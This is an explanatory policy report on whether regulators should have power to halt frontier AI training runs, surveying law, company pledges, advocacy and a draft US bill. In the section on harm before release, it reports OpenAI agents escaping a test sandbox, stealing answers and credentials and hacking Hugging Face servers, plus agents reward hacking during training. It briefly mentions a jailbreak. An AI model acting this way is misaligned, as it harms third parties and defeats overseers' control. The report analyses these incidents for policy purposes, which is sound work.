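# Should regulators have authority to halt a frontier AI training run in progress?

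## What a halt order would stop, and who can stop a run today

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained AI model into a working one by setting its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. A run lasts weeks or months and occupies a data centre full of specialised chips. A halt order would be a binding order by a public authority to stop a run after it has begun. The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time and which few companies build. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese developers.

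Today the developer can stop a training run at any time. No statute in the EU, the US or the UK expressly gives an official that power, though in a real emergency a government could try to interpret one of several older laws broadly enough to allow it.

### What happens during a run

Pretraining comes first. The developer starts with random weights and feeds the model huge amounts of text, split into fragments called tokens. At each step the model predicts the next token, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the model has broad knowledge but has learned little about how to be useful.

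Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, each managing around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run needed about 67 days of uninterrupted computing. Regulators care about the total because laws usually define frontier models by a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a duty applies. The EU's threshold is 10^25, which a run like Meta's would cross on about the eighteenth day. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it knows well in advance that the run will cross the threshold.

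A training run continues after pretraining ends, and everything from that point on is called post-training. The developer trains the model on worked examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the skills that worry governments, such as finding software flaws, can improve a great deal during post-training.

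Stopping a training run is technically easy. Hardware fails often, so training software regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of the Llama run, more than eight a day, and still kept the chips doing useful training over 90% of the time. A longer pause would leave equipment idle and let rivals gain ground. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, leaving Meta's cluster idle would cost about $790,000 a day. Newer clusters are larger, so idling them would cost more, but owners can use the chips for other work during a halt. The last checkpoint survives a halt, and whoever holds it can run it, copy it or resume training from it.

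Developers also monitor the prediction error continuously during a run and test checkpoints for dangerous skills. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, called for such tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining can look weaker than the finished model will be, because post-training brings out abilities that the raw model shows only inconsistently. An official deciding whether to halt a run would therefore have only partial results.

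### Orders that resemble a halt order

A halt order applies to one training run. A moratorium bans a whole class of runs for a period, whether or not anything has gone wrong in any of them. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to R&D World (2026). A deployment block forbids a model's release or forces its withdrawal, but on its own it doesn't stop the developer from training the model further to make it stronger.

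A company can use a model for its own coding and research for months before any customer sees it. A deployment block would not prevent this, and strictly speaking neither would a halt order, since running a model is not training it. Release is also a poor proxy for danger. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, as the chair of a Commons committee wrote in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that unreleased models can leak or be misused by people inside the company, and that any check required just before a launch will come under pressure to be quick. She would rather have the most capable models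 inside each company assessed regularly, say every quarter.

### What developers have promised

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the levels of risk it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below them. "Develop" covers training, so this appears to be a promise to halt. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them, and nobody can enforce the commitments.

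Company policies on pausing used to be firmer. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unilateral pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that a developer who stops alone mostly lets less careful ones take the lead. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 provided for halting development of a model with "critical" capabilities until adequate safeguards were specified, but also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. These are understandable responses to competition, but they make the commitment to pause weakest when competition is most intense, which is arguably when a pause would matter most.

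A joint pause would avoid this problem, and on 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal urging the top labs to consider one. According to R&D World, its reason was that recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors) looked like a real possibility fairly soon. But rivals who agree to hold back a product risk an antitrust claim. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reports that the suit alleges that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Public statements look like weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed pact to suspend training would be much easier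 to challenge in court.

Companies may have a lawful way to agree on a pause. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum on what US officials could do without new legislation, points to section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry. Section 708 lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives those who take part a defence against antitrust suits. The memorandum names agreements to pause, or to set a pace for larger training runs, as a possible use, though companies would still have to be willing to join.

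In the most prominent recent case of a developer holding back, OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in late September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. The case shows that internal safety checks can lead a company to shelve a launch, but it is not evidence that a company would stop a training run. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

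Promises cannot replace a legal power to halt a run, because a developer can rewrite its own promise, and an outsider who thinks the developer has misjudged the risk cannot make it stop. Promises can still supply some of the terms of such a power, as some of the laws below show.

### The European Union

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to products that reach the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models before a developer places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models still in research, development or prototyping.

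The exclusion is not clear-cut. Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross that threshold, which can happen before training ends. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks (including those arising from its development), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice have also committed to proceed with development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

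The Commission's strongest tool is Article 93, which lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider who refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine dates from 2 August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for amendments, the Digital Omnibus, dealt mainly with delaying the rules for high-risk systems and did not change Article 93.

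The Commission clearly has the power to block a model's deployment, but Article 93 probably doesn't let it stop a training run if the model has never reached the EU market. Article 2(8) is an obstacle, and the measures listed in Article 93 go no further than restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. If the model is already on sale, the Commission might argue that pausing further training is a "mitigation measure", though nobody has tested that reading.

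### The United States

No federal statute mentions halting a training run, so any authority to do so would have to come from older laws. Title I of the Defense Production Act authorises the President to make companies put certain contracts first and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. LawAI suggests that the government might use these powers to allocate scarce chips only to developers who meet its conditions, or to order the others to prioritise work other than potentially dangerous frontier models. Such an order comes close to a halt order, and LawAI judges that it would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act. No administration has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the priorities power to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop production. Critics of an earlier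 use of the Act on AI said that it concerns production and not restriction, but LawAI calls that objection legally dubious. Before using the Act at all, an official would have to establish which parts are in force, because Congress's last long-term reauthorisation, in 2019, ran only until September 2025.

Emergency economic powers are a worse fit for stopping a training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (50 U.S.C. 1701–1702) requires a declared emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and it covers transactions and property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. It might cover a run with foreign investors, customers or hardware, but mostly would not cover one that an American company carries out at home on its own chips.

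The present administration's approach focuses on release. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, R&D World reports, developers are to let officials examine a covered model up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, in what the order calls a voluntary framework. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The Center for American Progress, which is hostile to the administration, argues that the framework, completed in August and never published, is voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched on 26 June as a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request. The broad launch was cleared only in July. The example is persuasive evidence about release but not much evidence about training, which OpenAI had already finished.

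State laws regulate a developer's internal decisions more closely, but neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets a state official stop a run. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that cover internal use. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that ignored a pause commitment in its framework would break the law, though it may amend the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The amended RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, similarly requires published frameworks and incident reports, and provides for fines.

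In the US as a whole, no official has clear power to halt training. A President could try to do so under the Defense Production Act but would face a serious court challenge.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Export control is the one existing power that an American government has used to take a frontier model offline. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everybody (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sources told Axios that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

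The dispute began when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then other officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards on Fable 5 and reaching its hacking abilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

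The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which allow the Commerce Department to impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, by what officials call an "is informed" letter. Those rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. How well this fits an AI model depends on what exactly the government is controlling:

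- The weights fit best, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would bind foreign employees and hardly anyone else.
- Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, arguably count as "technology" under the regulations.
- Remote use of the running model is the doubtful one. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

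A ban on all foreign access therefore also depended on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous outputs, which was the point in dispute. Despite the legal doubts, Anthropic complied with the order the same evening. By November it had made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available.

The order in effect blocked deployment and, through its clause on foreign staff, partly restricted internal use. It did not restrict training. A similar letter controlling weights might slow a run badly, because it would bar many of a developer's researchers from handling checkpoints, and frontier labs depend heavily on foreign talent. But the developer could lawfully continue the run with American staff in an American data centre, because the power governs who may receive a technology and such a run exports nothing.

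### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law that applies to AI as patchy and confused, with no single body to co-ordinate the regulators. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models with their developers' consent, but it is not a regulator.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Commons published on 18 November as HC 689, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The fourth is insufficient control over internal pre-release deployment, training and containment. The seventh is headed "Power to stop", but the committee's summary describes it as a lack of powers to restrict or halt *deployment*. A statute that filled only the seventh gap, as summarised, would give no power to halt a training run. The committee also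 observes that firms headquartered in the US and China develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction, so even a well-drafted British halt order would apply to few runs.

Ministers have moved toward powers over incidents and suppliers. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that members of the House of Lords called in September 2026 for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, an "AI kill switch". On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said that the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. The government tabled a new clause to that Bill the same month. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers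 over foreign AI firms*, argues that if an energy company or data centre relies on a model, the clause could bring the developer within the Bill as a critical supplier, wherever in the world it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and penalise refusal. This is a critic's reading and probably close to the widest one available, but even it does not describe an order to stop training.

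One older statute might allow ministers to stop a training run in Britain if the danger were grave and close. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is insufficient. Under section 22, these regulations can prohibit specified activities. They lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven days unless Parliament approves them. No government has ever used them. No British official has a lawful power to intervene in a run that merely looks worrying.

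### China

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are China's nearest counterpart to the EU's rules on models. Whether they apply also depends on public availability. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Providers must use lawful training data (Article 7) and, for services able to shape public opinion, undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms (Article 17). Article 21 lets the authorities suspend a service. Neither the compulsory labelling of AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, nor the general provision on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, creates a halt order.

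The rules on research ethics cover more of the development process. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, institutions must submit certain research to an ethics committee, and algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion are among the work that also needs a second review by experts. The ethics committee may suspend or terminate a project it has approved, but it belongs to the company or university doing the work, so its power is closer to a compulsory internal control than to an official's authority to stop a project.

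Under China's published AI rules, a regulator can take a service off the market but has no express authority to stop the training of an unreleased model. But Chinese authorities also have wide national security powers and a great deal of informal leverage over domestic companies, so a developer told to stop would be unlikely to question the legal basis for the order.

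## Whether to grant the power: the arguments and who makes them

Most powers governments hold today take effect when a model is released to the public. Supporters of a halt order think this can be too late, and that competing companies will not stop on their own. Opponents doubt that an unfinished model is dangerous, or do not trust officials to judge when it is.

### Harm before release

Blocking deployment does not prevent the damage an unreleased model can do if spies steal its weights, if it escapes its developer's control, or if the developer uses it recklessly inside the company. A halt order keeps the developer from producing a more dangerous model to steal, but it otherwise does little against theft, since the last checkpoint survives and is still worth stealing.

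Loss of control before release was mostly hypothetical until July 2026. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model, and a stronger internal research model could carry out cyberattacks. The testers had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and confined them to an isolated environment without internet access. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing and hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models tried to steal the answers instead of solving the tasks. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal package server, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into the Hugging Face database that held the solutions.

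According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. An OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May, and a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

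A deployment block would have been useless here, because one model was already public and the research model, which did most of the work, was not for sale. An order to halt training would not have helped much either, because OpenAI was testing the models at the time. An official would have needed the power to stop an evaluation or restrict internal use.

The incident still provides some evidence for a power over training. OpenAI found that during one training run agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that the scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent broke into the program it had to recreate, copied the answer and earned a positive reward. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model is already using tools on real computers, so halting the run also halts the behaviour. OpenAI later paused two weeks of reinforcement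 learning and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Overall, the incident strongly supports a power over testing and internal use. It gives some support to a power over reinforcement learning and almost none to a power to stop pretraining.

One reply is that OpenAI only needed a better sandbox. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune (2026) that developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent one. If she is right, better containment would reduce but not remove the need for a power to intervene.

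But such a power would have been little use unless an official had heard about the warnings in May and June. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the laws of California, New York and Illinois required OpenAI to report even the breach. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, and the fourth requires deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, says that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal research model either.

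### Competitors who cannot stop alone

SmarterX reports that more than 1,300 AI lab leaders and researchers signed a statement in July 2026, Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to back an international plan to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

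Competition between developers is a better argument for a general rule than for a halt order. An order against one developer stops its training run while rivals continue theirs, which is the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its own promise to pause. The order helps only if every developer faces the same trigger and believes that officials would apply it to the others.

### What scientists and campaigners want

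Scientists came closest to asking for a halt order in October 2023, at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened it in Oxfordshire, with participants from China and the West. In the statement reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants called on governments to define "clear red lines" and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it. They also wanted developers of the most advanced models to show regulators, both during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross those lines. Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

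This goes further than a halt order in that the developer has to show that a run is safe, rather than the official having to show that it is dangerous. The later dialogues in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai developed the red lines but were less explicit about stopping a run.

Campaign groups mostly want something broader than the authority to halt a training run in progress. The best known are the Future of Life Institute; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded; PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands; and ControlAI, which lobbies mainly in Britain.

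| Who and when | Demand | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, Oxfordshire, October 2023 | Termination of systems that cross red lines; proof of safety to regulators during training | Halt order, in effect |
| Dialogues, Beijing, March 2024 | Registration of large training runs; red lines on self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception | No express halt order |
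| Dialogues, Venice, September 2024 | Proof to national authorities that systems under development or in use will not cross the red lines | Halt order by implication |
| Dialogues, Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers; global, verifiable red lines | No express halt order |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with governments to impose it if labs would not | Moratorium |
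| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | No superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Ban, with conditions for lifting it |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exception for armies | Moratorium |
| MIRI, November 2025 | Treaty forbidding runs above 10^24 operations | Ban above a cap |
| PauseAI, since 2023 | Treaty to pause training of the most powerful general systems until developers can show they are safe | Moratorium |
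| ControlAI, October 2024 | No superintelligence for 20 years; licences for large runs | Ban and licensing |

MIRI's cap is about one thirty-eighth of the computing used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so it would forbid every frontier run today. Its supporters do not want to rely on an official noticing trouble halfway through a run. If a dangerous model can hide its capabilities, or if they appear suddenly, a case-by-case order may come too late. Not everyone in the table should therefore be counted as a supporter of halt orders. Many would presumably accept the power as a first step but consider a law that stopped there inadequate.

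### "Regulate uses, not research"

The oldest objection is that an unfinished model has harmed nobody. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in April 2023 that he favoured regulating products that reach people but saw no point in regulating research and development. That October he told the Financial Times that such regulation was "incredibly counterproductive", and that debating existential risk was premature until someone had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat.

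Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023). He advises lawmakers to regulate performance rather than process, and sectors rather than technologies. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, likewise wants governments to punish harmful uses rather than regulate model development.

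LeCun's remark about cats is less convincing now than when he made it, but the principle behind it still has force. Most of what worries people about AI comes from its use, and a law on uses could cover a company's own use of its models. Such a law would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. The principle fails where nobody outside the company can see the use, or where the harm is too large for punishment afterwards to be much of a remedy. Even then, regulators could often inspect the company or restrict internal use without stopping a run. The objection is strong against halting pretraining because a benchmark score looks alarming, but weaker against halting a reinforcement learning run in which agents are already attacking other people's computers.

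### Arbitrary and political orders

The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic gave opponents of government intervention a good example. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the order "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". They expect companies to delay new models if officials keep using export controls without explanation. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they also say the government should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head".

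The risk that officials will abuse the power is arguably greater for training than for release. When officials block a public model, customers notice and outsiders can test the claim that it is dangerous. Only the company and the government would have seen the evidence for an order to halt a secret run, and a minister could threaten such an order to extract favours.

Supporters can reply that the June order came from officials stretching an old law, and that a new statute could require reasons, evidence and a quick court hearing. That reply is fair but incomplete, because a new statute would not by itself repeal the old powers, and a government that wanted to act arbitrarily could still use them. Thierer and Chilson's objection is much stronger against a vague power than a narrow one, and a legislature that cannot agree on a narrow power should take it seriously.

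### Incumbents and open models

LeCun also accused the companies calling for regulation of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Marc Andreessen, the venture firm's co-founder, compared them in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. He argued that big AI companies "should be allowed to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can", but without government protection from competitors.

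This argument applies better to licensing than to a halt order. A start-up has to pay to apply for a licence, but a halt order costs a developer nothing until it receives one, and the leading developers are the most likely to receive one. Current proposals also exempt small firms. Anthropic's (2026) proposal would cover only developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

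Such an exemption would not cover Meta, which has the most to say about open development, the release of model weights for anyone to download. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Zuckerberg wrote the same month that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

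Both sides can draw arguments from the Hugging Face breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single firm working in secret would solve AI safety, and his staff were investigating the attack with their own open-source models before OpenAI contacted them, as SiliconANGLE reported. But nobody can recall open weights after release, so a check before release is more important for open models than for closed ones. Blocking deployment would usually be enough, though, without halting training.

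### Rivals abroad

The British government's objection is mainly about access. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, as reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He opposed even a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

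Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right, but those terms would govern deployment. A British halt order would reach few frontier runs, so Reynolds's argument against that power is strong. It is weaker in the US, where a halt order would bind the leading developers. It is unclear how much ground they would lose to China during a halt. That depends on how long the halt lasts and whether other countries can verify and match it.

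### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic wants a strong government power over deployment. Its June 2026 framework would let an agency seek fines, bar a developer from deploying more models until it corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to go to court for these remedies as one option for preventing abuse. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is no longer sufficient.

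Anthropic's framework does not propose a power to stop training, yet two of the four risks it lists, loss of control and automated AI research, can arise before a model is released. Anthropic would require developers to assess the risks of internal use in reports at least every six months, but it never makes clear whether the agency could stop that use. The framework sometimes uses "deployment" to include internal deployment, so a generous reader might conclude that the agency could. Arnold and Llerena do not discuss the framework, but their argument applies to this gap. They expect that companies will usually run their strongest models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so they think the law should pay more attention to models that are not public.

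OpenAI has changed its position. In May 2023 its CEO, Sam Altman, proposed to the Senate an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

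OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (early June 2026) proposed a middle course. It would require developers to submit models for federal evaluation before release. But the evaluator could not block a launch, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in its critique.

OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face breach. Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He said that governments should set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce them. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.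 OpenAI is now closer to Altman's 2023 position than to his 2025 one, but it has not endorsed giving regulators the power to halt a particular training run.

### How support has moved since 2023

Calls for a pause were prominent in the spring of 2023, but much of the political support then faded. California's governor vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to back candidates who favoured light regulation. Some support for regulation remained, however. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

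In 2026 opinion shifted again, this time among people close to the technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face incident might not produce regulation by itself, but it followed other "wake-up moments" for American regulators, including the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. On the day Reynolds rejected a British law, the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn said on the same BBC programme that AI training should pause. Support for slowing down is now broader than in 2023 and includes people who run the companies, but few of these supporters have said that a public official should be able to stop a run against a developer's will.

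In three polls from 2023, most Americans surveyed favoured pausing or slowing AI development. On 3 April, YouGov told 20,810 American adults about the open letter and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development"; 69% said yes and 13% said no. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research group, put a differently worded question to 2,444 American adults and found 51% in favour and 25% against, so the wording matters. In July the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up, and 72% chose slowing down and 8% speeding up.

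Two years later the answers were similar. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. In Britain, 60% of the 2,344 adults YouGov surveyed for ControlAI in January 2025 favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. Campaign groups paid for several of these surveys, which is a reason for some caution, but Gallup's result was similar.

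None of those questions was about giving an official power over a particular run. The nearest evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in late 2024. Of these, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the *use* of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public. A politician could fairly cite that as support for a deployment block. Respondents might well support the same power over training if asked, but they might also hesitate over a model that nobody had used yet.

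## How to write the power: coverage, trigger, evidence and review

Anyone drafting a halt power has to decide which runs it covers, what an official must find before using it, what counts as proof, and who can overturn the order. The fullest American attempt is a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. Because the bill lists the three activities separately, the Secretary could stop a model's training without restricting products already on sale.

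Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House sent it to two committees the same day, and the bill tracker LegiScan listed no further action as of 9 September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models, according to Kelley (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill will die when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Other members are working on alternatives, and three of them published an outline for a "sweeping" safety bill in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy,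 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### How Section 8 would work

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect when officials serve it. It also binds affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps the developer break it, which could include a cloud provider.

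The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

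These deadlines are tight for the government. If a developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order issued on day 45 would run until day 135.

Courts can review a provisional order only on a claim that the section itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge checks whether the official weighed the evidence and gave a rational explanation. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

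Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. At the rental price assumed earlier, $2 per chip per hour, idling 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is only about twice the cost of obeying. A company that thought it was about to win the AI race might pay it. The criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, is probably the better deterrent.

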